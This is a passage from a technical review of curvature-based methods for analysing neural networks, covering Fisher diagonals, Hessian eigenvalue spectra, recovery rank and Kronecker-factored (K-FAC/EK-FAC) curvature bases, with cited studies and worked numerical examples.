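Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher diagonal by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on the game Breakout. The agent tolerated noise better when they put more of it on low-scoring weights than when they spread it evenly, so the ranking was informative. Noise confined to weights that the Fisher information marked as irrelevant should have been harmless, but it did as much damage as the noise shaped by the scores. The missing off-diagonal entries probably don't explain this,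 because their contribution averages out when the noise is independent. The estimate may have used too little data, or the noise may have been too large for a quadratic approximation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

Training on a new task moves weights in a coordinated way. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, elastic weight consolidation needlessly penalizes movement along the flat direction and underestimates the increase in loss along the steep one by half. Doubling λ would correct the second error but double the first. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a single direction and its curvature, which would describe this small network exactly. Even so, the diagonal's large gains in accuracy show that it can protect weights well enough when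 someone tunes λ.

Low-rank factorisation is harder for the diagonal, because deleting a rank-one piece changes a whole matrix of weights in a fixed pattern. Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*, therefore use Kronecker factors, as *The LLM Surgeon* does, with A for a layer's inputs and B for its outputs. They write A = L_AL_Aᵀ and B = L_BL_Bᵀ. The predicted cost of an error E in the weight matrix is then half the sum of the squared entries of

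L_BᵀEL_A.

Applying SVD to L_BᵀWL_A, dropping the components with the smallest singular values and reversing the transformation minimises this objective for a given rank. Plain SVD is the special case where A and B are both identity matrices. Hsu and colleagues replace one of them with a diagonal matrix.

In small networks trained on artificial data, the diagonal did reasonably well when the input features were uncorrelated and fell behind as correlations increased. The difference was much larger in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, which had a perplexity of 6.94 before compression:

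| Weights removed | Diagonal, shared scores | Layer inputs, no gradients | Kronecker factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.18 | 12.10 | 11.1 |
| 30% | 2,572 | 18.29 | 13.92 |
| 40% | 9,286 | 25.16 | 16.70 |
| 50% | 36,578 | 56.72 | 37.80 |

The diagonal method did far worse than SVD-LLM, the method in the third column, which uses no gradients. Kronecker factors did better than both. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the diagonal, because sharing scores discards some of its information. The Fisher estimate was also crude, because Chekalina and colleagues averaged the gradients of 128 examples before squaring them and used only 75 such batches.

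For interpretability, the diagonal can suggest which weights or layers to examine, but it can't identify the directions that a mechanism uses. In the earlier three-weight neuron, it gives weights 1 and 2 equal scores but doesn't show that the neuron depends mainly on their sum. A weight with a score of exactly zero also has no second-order interactions with any other weight, because |F_ij| can't exceed √(F_iF_j). A search for steep directions on the same data can therefore leave that weight out, provided the zero doesn't come from sampling too few inputs or labels.

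## Reading the eigenvalue spectrum

The diagonal scores each weight separately, whereas the eigenvalue spectrum (the list of all the eigenvalues of a curvature matrix) describes combinations of weights. In trained networks, nearly all the eigenvalues usually lie near zero, and a few outliers are much larger. In classifiers, the outliers largely reflect how the data divide into classes, and their sizes depend on how the weights are scaled. The evidence therefore doesn't justify treating the outliers as the network's important mechanisms and the rest as spare capacity.

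### A large bulk and a few outliers

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues computed exact Hessians for networks with about 5,000 weights. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons to sort points from k clusters into k classes. For k from 2 to 50, the number of eigenvalues above a visible gap matched the number of classes. They expected this because the Gauss-Newton matrix sums terms from all the examples, and if the examples in a class are nearly alike, their terms are too, which leaves only about k distinct directions.

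The count depends on where one draws the line between outliers and bulk. The appendix compares several rules, here for networks trained by gradient descent on all the data at once:

| Classes | ReLU, threshold at the bend in the plot | ReLU, largest gap | tanh, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 49 | 50 | – |

The ReLU networks have about one outlier eigenvalue per class if a person chooses the outlier threshold. This pattern doesn't hold for the tanh networks, whose neurons apply a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU.

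Sagun and colleagues also trained networks of four widths on the same 1,000 handwritten digits. The number and size of the large eigenvalues stayed the same as the networks widened, so the extra weights only enlarged the bulk.

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same shape in an image classifier with 28 million weights, and judged that the number of outliers was "arguably" the number of classes. He attributed the concentration of eigenvalues at zero to the network having so many weights and only 50,000 training images. With ten classes, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, by the limit given earlier, so at least 98% of its directions are flat whatever the network has learned.

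Papyan also computed separate spectra for the two parts of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and a residual term that comes from the network's errors. The Gauss-Newton matrix had outliers in about the same places as the full Hessian. The residual term had no outliers but accounted for most of the bulk. Papyan found that this term was never negligible, although Sagun and colleagues had argued that it fades as training progresses. The small eigenvalues of a training-loss Hessian are therefore a poor guide to what a network computes.

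Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, followed the spectra of image classifiers throughout training. After the first few hundred steps, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, which leaves fewer than 46 others in their smallest network of 460,000 weights. In networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's signals using their average and spread over a batch of examples, the outliers were far from the bulk. They were much closer when networks trained on the same data included this step.

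The bulk can matter as a whole even though each of its eigenvalues is small. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, in a network without batch normalisation, eigenvalues near zero made up almost half of the sum of the absolute values of all eigenvalues. If most of these eigenvalues are positive, the bulk accounts for nearly half of the predicted increase in loss from a random weight change spread evenly over all directions.

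### Outliers as class averages

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, explains the outliers by grouping gradients. Take an image of a cat and compute the gradient of the loss as if its label were "dog". The Fisher information is an average over such gradients, each multiplied by its own transpose and weighted by the model's probability for the label. Papyan groups the gradients by true class and alternative label, then splits each one into four parts: the overall mean, the class's deviation from that mean, the label's deviation within the class, and whatever is particular to the example. The cross terms average to zero, so the matrix splits in the same way. With C classes, each part produces its own group of eigenvalues:

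| Part of the gradients | Eigenvalues | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1, the largest | 1 |
| Differences between classes | C − 1 | 9 |
| Differences between alternative labels within a class | C(C − 1) | 90 |
| Differences between examples with the same class and label | The bulk | All the rest |

Papyan tested this by subtracting each part from the matrix, which made the corresponding group of eigenvalues disappear from the spectrum. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), he had already traced the largest outliers to class averages. The analysis covers only datasets with the same number of examples in each class.

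A step along one of these outlier directions changes the predictions for a whole class of examples together. Everything in the network that helps to recognise cats, from edge detectors in early layers to the output weights, can contribute to the average gradient for cats. A mechanism that matters for only a few unusual cats has little effect on that average, so its directions can end up in the bulk.

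### Where training makes progress

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, observed that the gradient soon lies mostly in the space spanned by the Hessian's top eigenvectors, and that this space changes slowly. They suggested that learning may happen largely within it. If so, the outlier directions would be a natural place to look for what a network has learned.

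Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed the observation about the gradient in a network without batch normalisation. They also found that the gradient was almost perpendicular to the straight line from the current weights to the final ones, which casts doubt on the conclusion.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) tested this by keeping only the part of each update along the top eigenvectors after some ordinary training, and the loss stopped falling. When that part was removed instead, the loss fell just as it did in ordinary training. *BSFA* (2025) reports that resizing the top part barely affected the speed of learning, while resizing the bulk part affected it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same pattern when several processors trained copies of a network and periodically combined their updates.

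A loss with two weights shows how the gradient can point mainly along a direction in which nothing is being learned. Let

L = ½(100a² + b²),

and start gradient descent at a = 0.1 and b = 1 with a learning rate of 0.02. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along a. The first step changes a by −0.2, to −0.1, and the next step brings it back to 0.1. Meanwhile, b shrinks by 2% at every step. After 50 steps, b's contribution to the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.07, while a's is still 0.5. Updating a alone would achieve nothing.

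Training may still need relatively few dimensions. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), a small network trained well when its weights could move only within a suitable space of about 300 dimensions. That space came from the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, rather than from the Hessian. The paper also reports that training fails in the "bulk", but there the word refers to part of the Jacobian's spectrum, so the finding doesn't contradict the experiments above.

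Given these results, high curvature along a direction at the end of training is weak evidence that the network learned much along it. The weights may have only bounced back and forth.

### Transformer language models

The transformer language models discussed earlier also have a bulk and outliers, but the meaning of the outlier count is much less clear. A language model has one class per vocabulary token, usually tens of thousands, so the rule from image classifiers would predict tens of thousands of outliers. Lanczos iteration finds at most one eigenvalue per step, so even the 1,200-step run by Meterez and colleagues could not have tested the rule. Token frequencies are also very unequal, unlike the balanced classes in Papyan's analysis.

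### Counting the directions a network needs

Matveev and colleagues call their count of the eigenvectors that a network needs its behavioural recovery rank. Using this count avoids having to draw a line between bulk and outliers. Let w be the trained weights, w₀ a reference point, and v₁, v₂, … the eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Keeping the first k gives the weights

w₀ + Σ (vᵢ·(w − w₀))vᵢ, summed over i from 1 to k.

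The recovery rank is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network reaches a chosen error or accuracy. Matveev and colleagues measured it in two settings:

| | Teacher and student | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | One, with 3 to 20 neurons | Two, each with 32 to 160 neurons |
| Number of weights | 73 to 430 | 26,506 to 152,970 |
| Inputs used for the Hessian | 2,048 | 10,000 |
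| Reference point | All weights zero | Weights before training |
| Training runs per width | 5 | 1 |
| Growth of the recovery rank | 10.8 per neuron up to the teacher's width, then 1.7 | Roughly proportional to the number of weights |

The researchers knew from the teacher's width how much capacity the task required. Each added neuron brings 21 weights, and the recovery rank grew by about half that number per neuron below the teacher's width, but by only 8% of it above. A shortage of data can't explain the change, because 2,048 inputs with ten outputs each allow 20,480 nonzero eigenvalues, far more than the number of weights. Matveev and colleagues also estimated from the data the width at which growth slowed, and got 9.5, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

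At one fairly loose error threshold, the recovery rank settled early in training. In students at least as wide as the teacher, it rose by at most 25 directions between step 1,025 and the end at step 4,000, while the test error fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000. At much stricter thresholds, the rank kept growing with width because many directions of small curvature began to matter. The number of directions a network uses therefore depends on the accuracy required.

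The digit classifiers showed no levelling off, although their final accuracies were all between 95.3% and 97.1%. Matveev and colleagues think the extra width added directions that mattered to behaviour. Wider networks might also spread the same ability over more directions, and the researchers say differences in optimisation still need to be ruled out. They could compute only the top 12,000 eigenvectors, so they set accuracy thresholds no higher than 92%, which is close to what a linear classifier achieves on these digits.

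The comparison covered three pruning methods, all without retraining: deleting the smallest weights, deleting the weights with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage saliency, and removing whole neurons. On the digits, all three had to keep more parameters than the recovery rank.

In the teacher–student networks, part of the gap between pruning and the recovery rank arose because the pruned networks were not adjusted to compensate for the deletions. When the researchers refitted the output layer after each deletion, the count for neuron removal also levelled off once the students were wider than the teacher, but the two methods that delete single weights still needed noticeably more weights as the students widened.

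Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, describe a similar mismatch in biology. The gene network that guides a fly embryo's development has flat directions, but removing any gene lowers its performance, even if all the other parameters readjust.

### Ranking directions for removal

An eigenvalue alone is the wrong ranking for removal, because the cost of removing a direction also depends on the weights' component along it. Extended to several eigenvectors and any reference point, the removal formula given earlier predicts that the behavioural loss rises by

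½ Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·(w − w₀))²,

summed over the removed directions. The best k directions to keep are therefore those with the largest values of λᵢ(vᵢ·(w − w₀))².

Suppose one direction has an eigenvalue of 10 and the weights have a component of 0.1 along it, while another has an eigenvalue of 1 and a component of 2. Removing the first component raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, and removing the second raises it by ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. Ranking by eigenvalue alone would keep the first direction and remove the second, even though removing the second raises the loss 40 times as much.

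Ranking by this product roughly halved the recovery rank in the teacher–student networks, and all three pruning methods kept more parameters than the lower count at every width. Matveev and colleagues nevertheless use the eigenvalue ranking in their main definition. That ranking depends only on the trained weights and the inputs, whereas the product also depends on the reference point. The product can also be large for a direction with a small eigenvalue, and an investigator who has computed only the top of the spectrum will miss that direction.

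Ranking by product is optimal only where the quadratic approximation holds, and rebuilding a network from a few directions moves the weights far. The approximation overestimated the behavioural loss when few directions remained and, in students wider than the teacher, underestimated it when many remained.

### Using eigenvectors to find skills learned during training

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses Hessian eigenvectors to study how a model acquires skills. A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns individual skills abruptly, because many sudden drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. The paper's method separates these drops by token and by weight direction.

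At regular checkpoints, they compute the Hessian's top eigenvectors, leaving out directions they already have. This gives a set of perpendicular axes. Between two checkpoints, the weights move by Δ, and the change in the loss on token x due to movement along axis b is about

(b·gₓ)(b·Δ) + ½λₓ(b·Δ)².

Here gₓ is the gradient of the loss on that token, and λₓ is its curvature along b, which they estimate from the curvature over the whole dataset. Adding up these changes gives a learning curve for every token along every axis. They then cluster tokens with similarly shaped curves. They discard axes along which the average loss rose during training, because the steepest directions often reflect oscillation.

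They first tested the method with 50 axes on a transformer with 9 million weights that had learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to know whether the method could find the skill of carrying a one from the previous digit.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carrying tokens in a cluster | Clusters with a breakthrough after the average loss levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
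| Loss changes along single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss changes along Hessian eigenvectors | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Comparing methods by their highest share favours those that produce many clusters, and the eigenvector method clusters the tokens separately for each axis. But the second axis alone gave a cluster in which 90% of the tokens involved carrying, so the result isn't just the best of many attempts.

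They also trained a transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 axes left after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as a token that follows a punctuation mark. One cluster contained cases where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

The experiments show that splitting the loss by direction can uncover skills that the average loss hides. The evidence for using Hessian eigenvectors in particular is weaker, because Kangaslahti and colleagues report that axes that take less computation would probably work nearly as well. They also warn that a top eigenvector may mix several concepts, which non-perpendicular axes might separate better.

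### Eigenvalues depend on how the weights are scaled

In the two-weight network with output uv and target 1, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the function unchanged. The Hessian at (10, 0.1) has v² = 0.01 and u² = 100 on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0, compared with 2 and 0 at (1, 1).

Matveev and colleagues give the general rule for how the ReLU rescaling described earlier changes the behavioural-loss Hessian. If the rescaling changes the weights from w to Dw, where D is a diagonal matrix, the Hessian changes from H to D⁻¹HD⁻¹. This generally changes both the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so two networks that compute the same function can have different recovery ranks.

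Rescaling can even create an outlier. Take a network with two separate products, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, each with a target of 1 and its own squared error. With all four weights equal to 1, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Changing a₁ to 10 and b₁ to 0.1 makes them 100.01, 2, 0 and 0. The first product now appears to be 50 times as important as the second, although the function has not changed.

Large language models can also be rescaled internally without changing the function they compute. Most contain scale vectors, which multiply each coordinate of a layer's normalised input by a learned number. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weight matrix immediately following a scale vector can absorb these numbers. Scale vectors contain only 80,640 of the roughly 1 billion weights in one Llama model, but they still affect curvature. The paper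 analyses a simplified model trained with noisy gradients and weight decay on the weight matrix. Unless the scale vector is decayed too, its entries and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grow without limit. Two language models that make similar predictions can therefore have different top eigenvalues because of a training setting.

Some quantities stay the same under rescaling:

| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
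|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Number of nonzero eigenvalues | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal Brain Damage saliency of u | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal Brain Damage saliency of v | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| wᵀHw, twice the predicted cost of deleting both weights | 4 | 4 |

Rescaling a weight doesn't change the saliency ½H_qq w_q², because the curvature falls by the same factor as the squared weight grows. For the same reason, multiplying each entry Hᵢⱼ by wᵢwⱼ gives a matrix that is safer to compare between networks. It measures each weight change as a fraction of the weight's current size. In the two-weight network, all four entries of this matrix are 1 at both points, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The matrix gives no information about weights that are currently zero, and it still changes under transformations that mix weights, such as those that can be applied to the value and output matrices of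 an attention head without changing the head's output.

Ghorbani and colleagues used a simpler correction, dividing the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. This removes the effect of rescaling all the weights together, but not the effect of rescaling individual neurons.

Reparameterizing a model can change the number of flat directions without changing the number of curved ones. For example, replacing the weights u and v with a single weight equal to their product removes the flat direction and leaves one curved direction. Folding a language model's scale vectors into the next layer is the same kind of change.

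### Why an outlier need not be one mechanism

Eigenvectors of a Hessian are always perpendicular, but the weight directions that different mechanisms depend on need not be. Suppose a network has two equally important mechanisms, one sensitive to changes along (1, 0) and the other to changes along (0.6, 0.8). If each adds half the squared change along its own direction to the behavioural loss, the Hessian is

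| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight 1** | 1.36 | 0.48 |
| **Weight 2** | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The first eigenvector points along the sum of the two directions and the second along their difference. The spectrum therefore suggests one major mechanism and one minor one, but neither eigenvector isolates one of the network's mechanisms.

Outliers can also appear in a network that has learned nothing. Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi (2025), in *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information*, studied networks with one hidden layer of random, fixed weights, in which only the output weights can be trained. The output is linear in those weights, so their Fisher information is the same before and after training. With ten normally distributed inputs and many hidden neurons, the top of the spectrum is approximately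 as follows:

| Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors | What a step along them adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 1 | A multiple of the input vector's length |
| 0.25 | 10 | A weighted sum of the inputs |
| 0.013 | 54 | Products of pairs of inputs, divided by the input vector's length |

These 65 directions account for about 97.7% of the sum of all eigenvalues, however many hidden neurons there are. They come from the ReLU function and the input distribution, not from a learned mechanism.

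The ten eigenvectors in the middle row share an eigenvalue, so only the space they span is well defined. We could choose eigenvectors that each correspond to a single input, but it would be equally valid to choose ones that each mix all ten inputs.

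## Kronecker-factored eigenvectors as coordinates for a layer

An eigenvector of the full Hessian has an entry for every weight in the network, and Lanczos iteration finds only the eigenvectors with the highest curvature. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) is less accurate but gives a complete set of eigenvectors for one weight matrix. Each of these pairs a single pattern over the layer's inputs with a single pattern over its outputs, so it is much easier to inspect than an eigenvector of the full Hessian.

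### Deriving K-FAC

A layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to produce the output Wa. Let g be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to this output, for a label y drawn from the model. Increasing the weight in row r and column c by a small amount changes output r by a_c times that amount, so the derivative of log p(y) with respect to this weight is g_r a_c. The gradient with respect to W is therefore gaᵀ.

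The layer's Fisher information averages products of these slopes. For the weights in row r, column c and row s, column d, the entry is the average of g_r g_s a_c a_d. For all pairs of weights together,

F = average of (ggᵀ) ⊗ (aaᵀ).

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, replaced this average of products with a product of averages:

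F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ.

A is the input covariance from layer-wise pruning. G is the output-gradient matrix from *The LLM Surgeon*, not the Gauss-Newton matrix. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, F has about 281 trillion entries, while G and A together have about 34 million.

### When inputs and gradients are related

K-FAC is accurate only if products of inputs are uncorrelated with products of output gradients. For example, a single weight might have an input that is 2 on half the data and 0 on the rest, and an output gradient that is also 2 on half the data and 0 on the rest. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared input, 2, by the mean squared gradient, also 2, and gives a curvature of 4 regardless of which examples have the nonzero values. But the Fisher information is 8 if the nonzero inputs and gradients occur on the same examples, and 0 if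 they occur on different ones. ReLU networks can easily produce such patterns, because a neuron that is off passes back no gradient.

The approximation is exact for each layer of a deep linear network with squared error. A sampled label differs from the network's prediction by random noise unrelated to the input, and each layer passes this noise back through a fixed matrix, so g is independent of a. Martens and Grosse show that the approximation is also exact if the inputs and gradients jointly follow a normal distribution.

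Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on a small, partly trained digit classifier. Summed over all pairs of weights in four layers, the error was 2,894, compared with an upper bound of 4,135 calculated from departures from a normal distribution. This comparison helps explain the source of the error, but not its size relative to the Fisher information. From plots of the Fisher matrix and its K-FAC approximation, they judged that K-FAC captured the "coarse structure".

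### One matrix, many tokens

A transformer applies the same weight matrix to every token, so the gradient for a sequence is the sum of g_t a_tᵀ over all positions t. Multiplying this sum by itself produces terms that link different positions. The usual form of K-FAC drops these terms and treats each position as a separate example.

Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, call this version K-FAC-expand. They prove that it is exact for deep linear networks with a separate loss at each position. It isn't exact even for very simple transformers, because attention lets one position affect the predictions at others. For image classifiers, which make one prediction from all positions, they describe a second version, K-FAC-reduce, which multiplies the average input by the summed gradient. Both versions sped up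 vision transformer training by similar amounts, but this gives little evidence about whether their eigenvalues agree.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains how correlations between tokens' gradients can distort the spectrum. The curvature of a sequence of T tokens is T times that of one token if the gradients are independent, and T² times if they are identical. Directions related to grammatical roles may be close to the first case, while directions related to a text's overall topic may be closer to the second.

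Merullo and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens and averaged over positions, so K-FAC could understate the curvature of a topic direction relative to a grammatical one by a factor of up to 512. The problem disappears in the last MLP layer because that layer processes each token separately and no attention follows it.

### The curvature basis

Let u_i be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ_i, and v_j the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j. The matrix u_i v_jᵀ has rank one. It takes the input's component along v_j and adds that multiple of u_i to the output. By K-FAC, the curvature along this change to the weights is

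(u_iᵀGu_i)(v_jᵀAv_j) = λ_i μ_j.

A layer with q inputs and p outputs has pq of these components. They all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so together they form a complete set of coordinates for the layer, called the curvature basis. If the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A, the coordinates of W are

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A,

and W is the sum of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ over all pairs. Changing coordinates loses nothing. The curvature λ_i μ_j describes how sensitive the model is to a component, while C_ij is the amount of that component in the current weights.

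The curvature mass of a set of components is the sum of their products λ_i μ_j. For the whole layer, it equals the sum of G's eigenvalues times the sum of A's eigenvalues. To simplify a layer, Merullo and colleagues keep components in descending order of curvature until their combined mass reaches a chosen fraction of the total.

For example, suppose A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, with eigenvectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). G has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.1, and each of its eigenvectors points along one of the layer's two outputs. Let W have rows (2, 1) and (5, 0). The first coordinate is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the other three are computed the same way.

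| Component | Curvature | Cumulative share of curvature mass | Coordinate of W | Predicted cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 2 | 67% | 2 | 4 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 0.5 | 83% | 1 | 0.25 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 0.4 | 97% | 3 | 1.8 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 0.1 | 100% | 4 | 0.8 |

Keeping 80% of the curvature mass means keeping the first two components. This leaves the first row of W unchanged and sets the second to zero.

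The last column is half the curvature times the square of the coordinate, as in the earlier removal formula. By this formula, removing the last two components increases the loss by 2.6, whereas removing the second and fourth would increase it by only 1.05. Neither curvature mass nor a ranking by eigenvalue alone depends on the coordinates of W.

### Comparison with principal components

The eigenvectors of A, which K-FAC uses as input directions, are the principal components of the layer's inputs, computed without subtracting the mean. They are ordered by how large the inputs are along them, regardless of whether the rest of the network responds. K-FAC adds output directions, ordered by how strongly the model's predictions respond to them.

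This lets K-FAC find flat directions that cannot be found from the inputs alone. If all inputs are perpendicular to v, changing the weights by any multiple of uvᵀ has no effect. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) prove in *CrispEdit* that any change to a layer that leaves its outputs the same for the chosen inputs is a flat direction. The layer can have other flat directions, because later layers may not use some of its outputs. If a tenth of the eigenvalues of A and a tenth of those of G are zero, using the inputs alone would identify 10% of the layer's components as flat, while K-FAC would identify 19%.

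K-FAC adds less information about the inputs. For a given output direction, λ_i is fixed, so K-FAC ranks the input directions exactly as principal component analysis does. A direction along which the inputs are often large still ranks high, even if it rarely affects the predictions.

### Comparison with singular vectors

Singular value decomposition also divides W into rank-one pieces, but it uses no data. If an input is always zero, a large weight on it can produce a large singular value without affecting the output. K-FAC would assign zero curvature to changes in that weight.

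On the other hand, the singular vectors are fitted to W, while the K-FAC directions are not. In the example, W has singular values of about 5.4 and 0.9. Keeping only the component with the larger singular value is predicted to raise the loss by 0.51, less than half the increase from keeping the best two of the four K-FAC components. The Kronecker-weighted SVD that Chekalina and colleagues use for compression combines the two approaches.

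Merullo and colleagues compared K-FAC directions with singular vectors in a 7-billion-weight language model by measuring how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different groups of input directions. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the K-FAC directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. The groups in between followed the same order from flattest to steepest. Singular vectors also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but without this consistent order.

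For this test, however, they projected the inputs onto the eigenvectors of A alone. The result is good evidence that principal components are useful input directions, but it doesn't test the output directions that come from G.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep K-FAC's eigenvectors but measure the curvature along each component directly. Their method, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC or EK-FAC, replaces λ_i μ_j with

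s_ij = average of (u_i·g)²(v_j·a)².

This is the exact Fisher curvature along u_i v_jᵀ, apart from sampling error. In the single-weight example, it gives the correct value, 8 or 0, instead of 4 in both cases. EK-FAC can also rank an input direction lower if the gradients are small whenever that direction is active.

George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix at least as well as K-FAC does, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. Rewriting the matrices in the K-FAC basis doesn't change this sum. In that basis, both approximations set every off-diagonal entry to zero, so they make the same errors there. EK-FAC gets every diagonal entry right, while K-FAC generally doesn't.

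The correction also partly accounts for dependence between tokens. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes finding the eigenvectors as if tokens were independent, then calculating each s_ij from the exact gradient of the whole sequence. This corrects the curvature along each component, but not the component's direction.

EK-FAC needs another pass through the data and more memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

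### How accurate the approximations are

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured how much each approximation contributes to the total error in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025). They studied influence functions, which use the inverse of the curvature matrix to estimate how leaving out training examples would change a model. Their networks had eight layers of 16 neurons, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They multiplied training gradients by an approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and measured how far the results were from the original gradients.

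| Source of error | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Using EK-FAC instead of each layer's exact block | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues instead of EK-FAC's | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

K-FAC's eigenvalues were the largest source of error early in training, but its eigenvectors contributed more by the end. The eigenvectors were not getting worse, because the total error shrank during training and their overlap with the true leading eigenvectors increased. That overlap was lower in deeper networks, which is a concern for language models because they are much deeper, though Hong and colleagues tested no transformers.

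Better curvature estimates gave better predictions of the results of retraining the networks on part of the data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) likewise reports better influence estimates with EK-FAC than with K-FAC, although EK-FAC did worse on convolutional networks than on MLPs.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from the correction in GPT-2-style language models. They compressed the gradients before applying K-FAC, which may have hidden a difference. They also tested whether the most influential examples contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, rather than how well the method predicted the effect of retraining.

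Influence functions and training both use the inverse of the curvature matrix, so good results in either don't guarantee that the approximation of the matrix itself is accurate. When Martens and Grosse ignored the links between layers, they got a reasonably good approximation of the inverse but a rather poor one of the matrix. Interpretability researchers who rank components by curvature rely on the matrix itself.

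Ikram and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They retrained a small image classifier on a new task while restricting weight changes to flat directions. Using K-FAC to find those directions preserved the old ability nearly as well as using the exact Hessian. This suggests that K-FAC can identify a large flat region even if the individual directions are imprecise. Merullo and colleagues warn that the very smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable.

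### Using the components for interpretation

The curvature basis takes little compute to find. Merullo and colleagues estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens, and the eigenvectors of these two matrices give every component in the layer, including the flat ones that a short Lanczos run can't resolve. The method is also unsupervised, because the labels come from the model and nobody has to specify which behaviours to look for. The components add up exactly to W, and their curvatures can help decide which ones to examine first.

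Each component is also relatively simple, because two vectors specify it completely. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, those vectors contain 8,192 numbers in total, whereas a general direction in the weight matrix has 16.8 million entries.

However, the input directions v_j must be orthogonal to each other, as must the output directions u_i, so a component, like a Hessian eigenvector, need not match a mechanism. A mechanism whose input and output patterns don't align with these directions is spread over many components. If its input pattern mixes ten of the v_j and its output pattern mixes ten of the u_i, it involves 100 components.

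The eigenvectors also may not pick out a layer's mechanisms when A or G has equal or nearly equal eigenvalues. Consider a layer with two mechanisms, one connecting input 1 to output 1 and the other connecting input 2 to output 2. Each is active on half the data. When one is active, its input and gradient have size 1, and the other's are zero. The true curvature is ½ for each of the two connecting weights and zero for the other two weights. But A and G each have two eigenvalues of ½, so any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors for either matrix.

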